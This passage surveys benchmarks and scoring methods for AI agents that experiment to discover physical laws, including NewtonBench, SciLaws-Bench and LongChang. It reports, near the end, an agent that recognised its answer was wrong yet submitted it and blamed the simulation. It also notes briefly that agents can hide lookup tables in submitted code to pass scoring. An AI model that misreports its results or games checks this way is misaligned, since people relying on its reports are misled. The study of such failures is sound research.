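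Each environment is a probability model, so a computer can estimate the information gain of any experiment. It draws many possible values of the unknown quantities and simulates an outcome for each. It then divides each outcome's probability under the values that produced it by its average probability under other values. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio. If every set of values gives each outcome the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the experiment.

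An agent's score is its regret, which is how far its experiments fall short of the best of 100 random ones. In the gravity example with exact measurements, an agent that chose masses of 3 and 3 would have a regret of 1 bit if the random experiments included a pair such as 1 and 3. Of the six models that Gandhi and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher regret but still predicted well in some environments, so scoring predictions alone would not have shown that it chose weaker experiments. All six models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

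The measure is limited because someone has to specify what the agent doesn't know. BoxingGym computes the gain for the unknown constants of the true model, but the agent may have the wrong kind of model. An experiment that would expose this mistake can score poorly if it does little to help estimate the constants. *Model Discovery Agent* instead applies the measure to the choice between rival models, as in the gravity example, and asks a language model for new candidates when none of the existing ones fits.

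Even this version depends on the agent considering the right competing laws. In the failed oscillator run, it seriously considered only one, so it had no uncertainty about which law was right. By this measure, no experiment could have taught it anything.

### Changing what the agent knows beforehand

Agents also choose experiments based on what they already know. To measure how much this matters, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, gave agents the same 97 physics problems with different amounts of background information. The agent can run up to 100 experiments, choosing values for the input variables and seeing the output, to find the equation that connects them. At the first level, it sees the full text of the problem and a description of every variable. Each further level removes some of this information, until the variables have only labels such as var_1. The table shows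 how often three models found the equation.

| What the agent sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem text, variable descriptions and usual names | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Variable descriptions and usual names | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Usual names only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Neutral labels only | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

The first level hardly tests experimentation, because its problems are ordinary physics problems and an agent with the full text can in principle derive the equation without measuring anything. The last level is closer to pure discovery from data, and every model scored about half as much there. On problems with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only at the first level.

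Agents experimented more when they knew less. In successful runs, Gemini averaged about 11 experiments at the first level and 21 at the last, and o4-mini went from 7 to 20. All four averages were far below the limit of 100.

But more information doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues found that a model sometimes solved a problem when given little information but failed when given more. In BoxingGym, Gandhi and colleagues told some agents what they were studying and gave others only unlabelled numbers. After ten experiments, the agents with unlabelled numbers often predicted better. Some of the informed agents had made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades equally in all directions from the centre, and never dropped it. The two benchmarks' results probably differ because the full text of a PhysGym problem is enough to derive the answer, while the background in BoxingGym only suggests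 what the answer might look like.

### Exploring without a task

All of these benchmarks tell the agent what to investigate, but scientists often have to notice for themselves that something is odd. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LongChang, which gives the agent no research task. The prompt contains only a description of the available actions and the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn."

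The agent works in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw, pick up and move. It can also design its own instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. The room has 15 versions. One follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one of these, heavier objects fall more slowly. The agent has up to 100 turns and then writes a report, in which every conclusion must cite the turns that support it.

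An LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks separately whether the law is correct and whether the evidence is sufficient. The law is correct if the report identifies what has changed, which objects the change affects and under what conditions. The evidence is sufficient if the recorded experiments justify every claim in the report with the stated degree of certainty. A report must pass both checks to count as a discovery, because a lucky guess can pass the first and a careful report of ordinary observations can pass the second.

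GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. Astra's evidence was sufficient in 97.6% of runs, but it identified the correct law in only 19.0%. In one room, for example, it showed that the red balls it tested attract each other but didn't establish how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check.

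The contrast between those two models depends heavily on the judge. A report fails the evidence check if it makes a single unsupported claim, so it can contain a well-tested law and still score nothing. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, and the judge comes from the same company as Astra. I trust the finding that complete discoveries are rare more than the size of the gap between Astra and Opus.

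Some models missed a discovery because they didn't follow up on something strange. In one room, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed the collision test it had planned and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball restart too, but carried on with its original plan.

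Astra also ran an experiment that illustrates information gain. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball change colour when they collide. The balls might be swapping colours, or each might be flipping to the other colour. Another collision between a red ball and a blue one can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict one ball of each colour. Astra therefore collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls swap colours and turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which is consistent with swapping.

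When Yang and colleagues gave Astra an explicit task and a clue about the room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, and it needed fewer turns. Astra received both at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. Astra still failed in most runs after being told what to look for, so noticing that something is odd can't be the only difficulty. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because Astra stopped after about 40 in both cases. Taking away its ability to build instruments lowered the rate to 4.8%.

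The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite mistake, finding a law that isn't there. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room, either because they claimed an altered law or because they explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have explained the difference. Astra had no reports rejected here.

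### Do more experiments lead to more discoveries?

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from October 2026, suggests that it is easier to get an agent to experiment than to discover something. The benchmark first teaches the agent a theory and then places it in a world where the theory fails. According to the theory, every object works independently at its own rate, which is exactly true of the examples in the introduction. In the main world, several objects can secretly be one individual, and they take turns to act. At the end of each cycle, scheduled maintenance combines 36 objects into nine individuals, and most of the objects become inactive.

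The agent can take up to 200 actions to explain why this happens. Near the end, it must also predict three instrument readings after an intervention it hasn't seen before. Li and colleagues list 18 findings that an agent could make along the way. They count a finding only if the agent has both collected the evidence and written down the conclusion.

Eleven models withdrew the theory's main assumption in 46.1% of their runs on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals. Li and colleagues then gave the agents a document that describes the hidden law in general terms. With this document, the agents intervened in the world 14.8 times per run instead of 5.0, but made only about one more of the 18 findings. Putting related measurements side by side added about half a finding.

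Li and colleagues also tried a harness that makes the agent keep rival explanations and design tests that could refute them. With this harness, runs without any intervention dropped from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. Findings rose by only 0.26 per run, an increase that could be due to chance.

Stronger systems made more findings per run. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, made 7.6 and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, made 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the other models on the same versions of the world. Still, no system predicted all three readings correctly within 200 actions. Claude Fable 5.1 did so once with 600 actions and both kinds of help.

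The limit on actions doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A script that follows the intended route collects the necessary readings in 39 actions, although whoever wrote it knew where to look. No human has tried the world, so it isn't clear how well a human scientist would do. In one longer test, GPT-5.6 Sol had 2,000 actions but gathered no new evidence between action 168 and its final prediction, and waited instead.

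## How is a submitted law scored automatically?

A benchmark can score a submitted law by comparing its predictions with the true values or its formula with the hidden one. The two methods can rank the same answers differently, and there is no standard choice. Yu and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks and followed each one's official scoring code, so they used a different set of measures for each.

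The altered law of gravity from earlier, F = G′ × m1 × m2 / r^1.5, shows how the disagreement arises. In this example, G′ is 1, m1 × m2 is 8, and the benchmark tests each submission at distances of 1, 4 and 16. Submission A has the right formula but doubles G′. Submission B uses an exponent of 1.6 instead of 1.5 and is otherwise correct.

| Distance | True force | Submission A | Submission B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
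| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.095 |

B's predictions are much closer. But A has the right structure, and one more measurement would be enough to correct its constant.

### Measures of predictive error

The simplest measure is the mean squared error. For N test points with true values y and predictions ŷ, it is

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (ŷ − y)²

A scores 21.7 and B scores 0.006. These numbers depend on the unit of force, so they mean little by themselves. The normalised mean squared error removes the unit by comparing the errors with the spread of the true values around their mean, ȳ:

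NMSE = Σ (ŷ − y)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

A perfect law scores 0, and a law that predicts the average force at every distance scores 1. B scores 0.0005. A scores 1.74, so by this measure it is worse than always predicting the average.

Many papers instead report R², which is 1 − NMSE. SRBench counts a law as accurate if its R² is above 0.999 (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*). B's R² is 0.9995, so B would pass.

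The largest values dominate all of these measures. About 98% of A's squared error comes from the shortest distance. A clearly wrong law that gave a force of 8 at distance 1 and no force at 4 or 16 would have an NMSE of only 0.027. For comparison, DiscoverPhysics requires a normalised error below 0.1 for its particle paths.

Zheng and colleagues chose a different measure for NewtonBench because physical quantities can span many orders of magnitude. The root mean squared logarithmic error is

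RMSLE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1))² ]

where log is the natural logarithm. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so for large values the RMSLE reflects the factor by which a prediction is wrong. A's three differences are 0.636, 0.405 and 0.105, which gives an RMSLE of about 0.44. B's are 0, −0.067 and −0.027, which gives about 0.042.

The 1 in the formula keeps the logarithm defined when a value is zero, but it also makes errors in small values count for less. A is wrong by a factor of 2 at every distance, yet its differences shrink as the force gets weaker. This makes the score depend on the unit again. In a unit 1,000 times larger, the true forces would be 0.008, 0.001 and 0.000125, and A's RMSLE would fall to 0.005. Kabra and colleagues count a law as numerically exact if its RMSLE is below 0.01, so A would count as exact in the larger unit even though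 its constant would still be twice the true one.

Zheng and colleagues also remove outliers before computing the score. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the score, but it could hide a region where a law fails badly.

*LLM-SRBench* uses NMSE together with a stricter measure, accuracy to tolerance. A law passes only if its largest relative error stays within a limit τ:

max |ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ τ

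With a limit of 10%, B fails because its prediction at distance 16 is 24% too low. This measure catches errors in small values that the others miss. But a single bad point is enough to fail a law, and the relative error becomes very large wherever the true value is close to zero.

### Which inputs should the benchmark test?

B's force divided by the true force is r^−0.1, so its predictions get worse with distance. B predicts 76% of the true force at a distance of 16 and only about 40% at 10,000. Beyond a distance of 1,024, it is wrong by a larger factor than A. NewtonBench tests its gravity laws on 5,000 points with distances between 1 and 10, where B would be at most 21% too low.

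Adding distant points doesn't necessarily help. If the benchmark included 10,000 as a fourth test distance, B's RMSLE would improve from 0.042 to 0.036. The forces at that distance are so small that the added 1 hides the error, and the average then includes another apparently perfect point. The inputs and the error measure therefore have to be chosen together.

A narrow range can even make two different theories look the same. Matsubara and colleagues give the example of the Lorentz transformation, which relates the measurements of two observers in relative motion. The older Galilean transformation leaves out a factor that depends on their relative speed. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly Earth's speed around the Sun, that factor differs from 1 by about five parts in a billion, so no realistic score could distinguish the two formulas. At half the speed of light, it differs from 1 by 15%.

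The original Feynman datasets have this problem because they use standardised ranges, in which even the speed of light varies from 1 to 5. Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the datasets as a benchmark called SRSD, with the true physical constants and ranges based on typical experiments. They usually spread the values over a hundredfold range on a logarithmic scale, so both small and large values get tested. Zheng and colleagues based NewtonBench's test inputs on this approach.

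For its invented laws, *LLM-SRBench* also tests each formula outside the range of the data the model received, where all the methods had larger errors. This is a useful test of whether a formula has the right structure, because a wrong formula can fit the data closely within that range and still be inaccurate outside it.

### What counts as the same formula?

Two formulas are symbolically equivalent if they have the same mathematical structure, usually ignoring the values of constants. By this standard A is correct and B is wrong, the reverse of the ranking by predictive error. But what counts as ignoring constants differs between benchmarks.

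SRBench accepts a formula if adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a constant gives the true law. *EditSR* (2026), a paper on symbolic regression, still uses this rule. A passes because halving it gives the true law. The rule seems too generous, because a law of gravity that added 5 units of force at every distance would also pass.

SRBench's rule can also be too strict. Hooke's law gives the force needed to stretch a spring, and one of NewtonBench's altered versions of it is F = 2 × k1 × x² + k2 × x. An agent might find this structure but estimate k1 slightly too high and k2 slightly too low. No single correction fixes both errors, so the formula would fail SRBench's rule. Zheng and colleagues would accept it, because they ignore the value of any constant that plays the same role in both formulas.

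Exponents are an exception in NewtonBench. Zheng and colleagues treat them as part of the structure, so an exponent of 2.02 doesn't match an exponent of 2, which rules out B. However, some of the hard laws have e (2.71828…) as an exponent, and the scoring instructions don't specify how many decimal places an agent has to get right.

Kabra and colleagues ask whether any values of the constants would make the submission equal to the true law. Taken literally, this rule favours submissions with many constants. If an agent submitted G × m1 × m2 / r^p and p counted as a constant, the formula would pass even if the agent had estimated p as 1.6. A submission with an unnecessary term, c × sin(r), would also pass because c could be zero.

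### Why algebra software can fail

The usual way to check whether two formulas are equal is to subtract one from the other, simplify the result and see whether it is zero. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can simplify x + x + x, 4x − x and x + 2x to 3x. But software simplifies by applying a limited set of rewriting rules, so two equal formulas can end up in different forms.

Zheng and colleagues give a pair of formulas for the speed of sound that shows the difficulty:

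v = √(γ × R × T² / M^1.5)

v = R* × (T⁴ × γ² / M³)^0.25

Here γ, T and M describe the gas, and R and R* are constants. The formulas are equivalent if R* is the square root of R. The software can establish this only if it is set up to adjust the constants and to treat all the quantities as positive. A negative γ, for example, would make the first formula the square root of a negative number but would not affect the second. Zheng and colleagues call rule-based checks brittle for reasons like these but don't report how often such checks fail.

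Better software would handle more cases, but none can handle all of them. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved this for formulas built from a variable x, ordinary numbers and π using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such formula, whether it equals zero for all x. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no algorithm can decide for every pair whether they are equal.

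Roughly, the reason is that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. A formula can therefore encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. Richardson's theorem applies to NewtonBench's operators because the absolute value of x can be written as √(x²).

The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but it probably explains few failures because the formulas in these benchmarks are short. A failed check is more likely to come from a missing rewriting rule or an unstated assumption.

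### Testing at random points

Showing that two formulas differ is much easier, because it takes only one input at which their values differ by more than rounding error. A benchmark can therefore evaluate both formulas at random inputs. If it finds no such difference, the formulas are probably the same.

For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes "probably" precise. Suppose two different polynomials have total degree at most d, meaning that the exponents in any one term add up to at most d. If a tester picks each input independently and at random from a set of n numbers, the probability that the polynomials give the same value for those inputs is at most d/n.

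For example, m1 × m2 and (m1 + m2)² / 4 agree whenever the two masses are equal, so an agent that experiments only with equal masses can't tell them apart. Both expressions have degree 2, so if the tester picks each mass at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, the lemma limits the chance of a misleading match to 2 in 1,000. (The actual chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of picking equal masses.) The chance that three independent tests all produce misleading matches is at most 0.002³, or 8 in a billion.

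The lemma also covers fractions, because the tester can multiply out the denominators, and it covers r^1.5, because replacing r with s² turns it into s³. But it assumes exact arithmetic, and there is no comparable guarantee for formulas with sines or exponentials. For example, adding the term exp(−10^10 × (r − 3)²) to a law changes the force by 1 at a distance of 3 and by almost nothing at nearly all other distances. A test at thousands of random distances between 1 and 10 would probably miss it. An honest agent is unlikely to submit such a term, but agents submit programs, which can contain special cases or even a lookup table instead of a formula.

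A direct comparison of values would also reject A, whose constant is wrong. To allow for one wrong multiplying constant, the tester can check whether the ratio of the submission to the true law is the same at every distance. A's ratio is always 2, while B's falls from 1 to 0.87 to 0.76. If there are several constants, the tester can fit them to the true law before comparing. DiscoverPhysics does something similar with a submission's open constants, but then scores predictions rather than structure.

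### A language model as the judge of equivalence

Zheng and colleagues instead used a language model, Nemotron-ultra-253b, as a judge to compare formulas. The judge receives the hidden law, the submitted function and a description of the variables. Its prompt includes seven worked examples and the rule that names and constants may differ but exponents may not. The judge reasons step by step, then outputs yes or no.

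The judge agreed with human experts on 118 of 120 labelled pairs of formulas (98.3%). A much smaller model, Nemotron-nano-8b, agreed on only 83.3%. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 93.3% with no examples in the prompt to 98.3% with all seven.

Two disagreements in 120 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 6%. Errors at that rate would hardly affect GPT-5's ten-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on NewtonBench, but they could matter when comparing models only a few points apart. The estimate also holds only if the 120 pairs are about as hard to judge as the laws agents submit.

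GPT-4.1 also disagreed with the experts on two pairs, and Zheng and colleagues looked at both. In one, it failed to see that these are equal:

log(N0^1.5) × exp(−λ + √t)

exp(log(1.5 × log(N0)) − λ + √t)

Evaluating both formulas at a few random inputs would have shown no difference, so a numerical test would guard against this kind of mistake with little computation.

In the other pair, GPT-4.1 accepted a formula with a base-10 logarithm in place of the natural logarithm. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error, but that is debatable, because a base-10 logarithm is the natural logarithm divided by about 2.303, and under the prompt's rules the judge should ignore differences in constant factors. In one of the worked examples, a law with no visible constant counts as a match for a law that has one. GPT-4.1 may have applied the written rule correctly, in which case the rule needs fixing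 rather than the judge.

*LLM-SRBench* uses GPT-4o in the same role, after removing the constants from both formulas. Two of the benchmark's makers checked 130 problems and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6% of them. But comparing a formula with a known answer is far easier for a language model than grading a whole research report.

### Partial credit for a formula

Symbolic equivalence is all or nothing, so an agent that gets one symbol wrong scores the same as one that submits nonsense. Matsubara and colleagues proposed giving partial credit by tree edit distance. They write each formula as an expression tree and count the fewest changes that turn one tree into the other. A change can insert, delete or rename a single node. They then divide by the size of the true tree:

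normalised distance = min(1, number of changes / number of nodes in the true tree)

A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the worst score. Before building the trees, the scorer simplifies both formulas with SymPy and replaces the numerical constants with a symbol. If those constants include exponents, as a literal reading suggests, B would count as a perfect match.

The expression tree for gravity shown earlier has nine nodes. If a submission adds the masses instead of multiplying them, one change corrects it, so the distance is 1/9, or 0.11. A submission that leaves out the second mass needs two changes, for a distance of 0.22. Replacing the division at the top of the tree with multiplication also gives a distance of only 0.11, even though the predicted force would then grow as the masses move apart. The measure counts changes to symbols and ignores how much those changes affect the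 predictions.

The scale is also less informative near 1 than it looks. If an agent submitted only the constant G′, its expression would need eight more nodes, for a distance of 0.89. Many average scores on SRSD's hard problems are above 0.9, which may be no better than answering every problem with a single symbol.

Edit distance can still separate programs that an equivalence check scores the same. Matsubara and colleagues tested eight symbolic regression programs on a version of their data with irrelevant variables added. On the medium problems, six recovered no formulas, but those six had average distances ranging from 0.84 to 1. Edit distance also matched human opinion fairly well. When 23 people with doctorates or in doctoral programmes rated how close formulas were to the true ones, their ratings correlated significantly better with edit distance than with R².

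*GESR* (2026) still uses this measure, on which lower scores are better. Its new symbolic regression program scored 0.602 on the hard SRSD problems, compared with 0.744 for PySR. On the easy problems, PySR was slightly ahead, with 0.448 against 0.496. But Matsubara and colleagues had measured 0.269 for PySR on the same problems. Running time and settings evidently matter a lot, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

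### Scoring a network

Some hidden answers are networks instead of formulas. In one of Kabra and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent has to find out which genes control which others by raising or lowering the activity of chosen genes and observing how the rest respond. Its answer is a list of edges, each with a direction and a sign that shows whether one gene activates or represses the other. Unlike a formula, a list of edges can't be rewritten in an equivalent form, so a computer can check it exactly.

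The standard measures start with precision, the share of the submitted edges that are correct, and recall, the share of the true edges that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a signal S activates gene A, A activates B, and B activates C. An agent might find all three edges but add a fourth from S to B. The mistake is natural because raising S does raise B, but only through A. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.86. An agent that ignored the data and listed all 20 possible edges among five nodes would also have a recall of 1, but its precision would be 3/20 and its F1 would be 0.26.

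Kabra and colleagues also report how often the whole network is exactly right, and how often the signs are right. An exact match is very unlikely to happen by chance, since five nodes allow about 3.5 billion signed networks. Their own harness achieved an F1 of 72.5% but recovered the exact network in only 31.1% of tasks. When they added noise to the measurements, F1 declined slowly, but exact recovery fell sharply even at moderate noise levels.

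The signs were the easiest part. The harness got 98% of them right, but a method that chose its experiments at random got 84%. That method's F1 was only 35.6%, and it found the exact network in 2.2% of tasks. Reporting sign accuracy alone would make random experimentation look far more successful than it was.

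## Can a law predict well and still be wrong?

A law fits the data if its predictions are close to the measurements. It recovers the mechanism if it has the same structure as the process that produced the data. The agent has evidence for the law if its experiments rule out the plausible alternatives. An agent can achieve one of these without the others.

In the world with altered gravity, a law with an exponent of 1.6 instead of the correct 1.5 fits the data well at short distances but has the wrong mechanism. An agent that guesses 1.5 after a single measurement has the right mechanism but almost no evidence for it. An agent that tests only equal masses can have excellent evidence about how gravity depends on distance and still be wrong about how it depends on mass.

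Most of the scores described so far measure fit or structure. LongChang, which also checks an agent's evidence, is an exception.

### Good predictions, weaker explanations

DiscoverPhysics scores predictions and explanations separately, and a different model came first on each. GPT-5.5's average prediction error was 0.002, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the higher explanation score, 0.61 against 0.59. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and conceptual understanding do not always occur together.

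The explanation scores only weakly support this, because Opus leads by 0.02 and each score has a standard error of 0.03. The judge, an older Claude model, might also have favoured Opus. Wiemann and colleagues reply that the same judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the models had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments. That makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still account for Opus's lead.

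The effect of extra rounds, described earlier, is better evidence. After round 4, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling, but its explanations didn't improve significantly. Opus's explanations improved up to 16 rounds. Opus also passed more worlds, even though its predictions were less accurate on average.

### Scoring fit, validity and structure

SciLaws-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, separates these measures more fully. In SciLaws-Real, the half with fixed data, the agent has up to 30 turns to analyse the data and submit a formula. The benchmark tests the formula on held-out data, which often come from different conditions, such as later years or a wider range of inputs. In 52 of the problems, the data come in groups, such as different crystals, and the formula must have the same form for every group, though a few of its constants can differ between groups.

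Nobody knows the true law behind real data, so the benchmark compares the agent's formula with the best published one:

fit score = 1 − ½ × (error of the agent's formula / error of the best published formula)

A formula that has the same error as the published one scores 0.5. Halving that error gives 0.75, and perfect predictions give 1. A formula with at least twice the published formula's error scores 0. Where the measure is R², the error is 1 − R².

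A separate validity score measures whether the formula makes scientific sense. Each problem has a rubric based on the research literature. Some items require certain behaviour, such as a quantity never becoming negative or rising with temperature. Others require a particular variable or term. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, runs the formula to check these items, and the score is the share of items the formula satisfies. The score drops to 0 if the formula hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants in its code.

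In SciLaws-Parallel, the half with simulated worlds, the agent starts without data and has up to ten rounds of experiments. In total it can test about as many points as the real training data contain. Here a hidden law exists, so the judge ignores predictions and scores only the structure, on five levels:

- 0: the formula is invalid or unrelated to the hidden law.
- 0.25: it has relevant variables or the general trend.
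- 0.5: it contains the published formula from which the hidden law was made.
- 0.75: it also contains most of the added terms.
- 1: it has the complete structure, with consistent signs and sizes for the constants.

Five experts scored 135 submissions, and the judge's structure score matched their combined label 66.7% of the time and was within one level 98.5% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about as well. But one level separates a nearly complete law from a complete one, so the share of complete laws is less certain than the average score.

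The table shows average scores, in percent, for six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |

GPT-6 completely recovered 42% of the hidden laws, but its average structure score is much higher because a formula earns half the credit for the published part alone. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14 points on structure but by only about one point each on fit and validity, and both of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A benchmark that scored only fit would have missed most of the improvement.

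A fit score of about 50% means that the best models roughly match the published formulas on average. The average model beat the published formula 36% of the time when no model could recall that formula, and 12% of the time when every model could. Perhaps the better-known formulas leave less room for improvement.

### Does the better-fitting formula make more sense?

Huang and colleagues checked, for every pair of models whose formulas fitted the same real data unequally well, whether the better-fitting formula was also more valid. It was in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting pairs with equal validity as half an agreement, where 50% would mean no connection. The share rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4. Counting ties this way pulls the result towards 50%, so it somewhat understates the connection. Still, a small advantage in fit is very weak evidence that a formula makes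 sense.

One problem is about how readily gold absorbs neutrons of different energies. Absorption is much stronger near certain energies, called resonances, which appear as peaks in the data. Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, with a score of 0.73, meaning it closed nearly half the gap between the best published formula and perfect prediction. But its formula includes a second peak near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. A formula with a false peak can still fit well if the peak improves the curve elsewhere or if few measurements lie close to it. The formula satisfied two of the five rubric items, and its validity score was 0 because it also failed the check for hidden tables and constants.

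A formula can also behave sensibly in every way the rubric checks and still predict badly. In a problem about the electric charge inside a proton, the agent had 37 measurements at energies up to 1.83 (in the problem's units), and the test ran from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas, all with an error of about 0.012 on the training data, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. It chose one that fell smoothly and satisfied the whole rubric, but its fit score was 0.44, below the published formula's. Seven other models satisfied the whole rubric and had a fit score of 0. Validity therefore isn't the same as recovering the mechanism either.

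These disagreements don't show in the models' average scores. Models that fit the real data well on average also tend to have a high average structure score in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.83. For GPT-6 alone, though, the correlation between the two scores across problems is only 0.06, so a good fit to the real data on one problem is almost no help in predicting whether it found the hidden law in the simulated version.

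### Finding a good law and submitting a worse one

An agent usually tries many formulas before submitting one. Huang and colleagues reran the code from the single-group problems in SciLaws-Real and used the held-out data to score every formula they could recover. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula it had tried scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. The difference was only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

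These gaps overstate the agents' mistakes, because the agents couldn't see the held-out data, and with many candidates, one will usually beat a sensible choice by luck. In a more convincing experiment, GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem 20 times and then chose among its own answers. When it chose from groups of five, 60% of the time another answer in the group was better on fit or validity and at least as good on the other, so it wasn't just trading one for the other. Going from 5 answers to 20 raised the best available fit score by 4.5 points and the best validity score by 5.3, but the chosen answers improved by less than 2 points on either.

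GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake on the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958. In the simulator, the hidden law was an exponential:

CO2 = A + B × exp(k × (t − T0))

The agent fitted an exponential of this kind but then submitted a quadratic, although it had been told that the score depended on the structure. It scored 0.25. On the real data, the same model submitted a cubic trend with a yearly cycle and scored 0.78 for fit, better than a published formula with 12 constants.

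The quadratic was a reasonable approximation. A rough calculation from its coefficients suggests that a suitable exponential would stay within about 1 part per million of it throughout the permitted period, 1958 to 2026. The concentration rises from about 315 to 428 parts per million over that period. By 2100, the two curves would be more than 100 parts per million apart, so the choice between them matters far more for a forecast than for predictions within the data.

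### Can another model use the explanation?

Both DiscoverPhysics and SciLaws-Bench rely on a judge with a rubric or an answer key. BoxingGym instead has the agent write down what it learned from its experiments, then tests whether a second language model can predict the results of new experiments from that explanation. If the agent understood how dugongs grow, for example, its explanation should let the second model predict a dugong's length at an age the agent never measured.

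With this method, nobody needs to write a rubric, and vague explanations should score badly. But Gandhi and colleagues define these environments with partly random outcomes, so even a perfect explanation can't produce perfect predictions. The score also depends on the second model, which may misread a good explanation or fill the gaps in a poor one from its own knowledge.

The larger limitation is that the test still measures prediction. An agent could explain its quadratic for carbon dioxide clearly, and the second model would predict well for any year up to 2026. The test shows whether an agent can communicate what it found, which a program full of fitted constants may not do, but not whether the explanation is true.

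### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The most extreme gap between prediction and mechanism comes from a model trained only to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

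Kepler could also predict orbits. Newton went further, because the force in his law explains the orbits and applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the transformer additional training to predict the force on each planet. They then used PySR, the symbolic regression program, to find a formula that matched its force predictions.

They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't contain the distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led PySR to Newton's law every time.

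The comparison seems a little unfair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which can barely be inferred from a light planet's orbit, and the comparison method was given the mass. That can't explain the whole failure, though, because the transformer still predicted the forces poorly in another test, where Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered.

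I would conclude only that the transformer learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. I wouldn't conclude that it learned five laws of gravity, because PySR returns some formula for any set of predictions, however poor, and may return a different one for each sample.

In a small test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. Newton's law appears many times in their training data, so lack of exposure to it can't be the cause. All three models are now old, but the result suggests that a model can learn a law without recognising where it applies.

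### Do agents use their own evidence?

None of these scores shows how an agent reached its answer. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight areas, from simulating materials to identifying unknown molecules, and analysed 626 of the reasoning traces, which record what an agent thought, did and observed.

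Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It then linked steps that depended on each other, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. A result with no link to any later step counted as ignored evidence.

By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. In 53%, they made a claim they never tested. They revised a hypothesis after seeing evidence against it in only 26%. In 7%, they tested the same hypothesis in several independent ways.

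In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, but it then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. In another run, it simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote that the candidate was wrong, then submitted it anyway and attributed the difference to the simulation.

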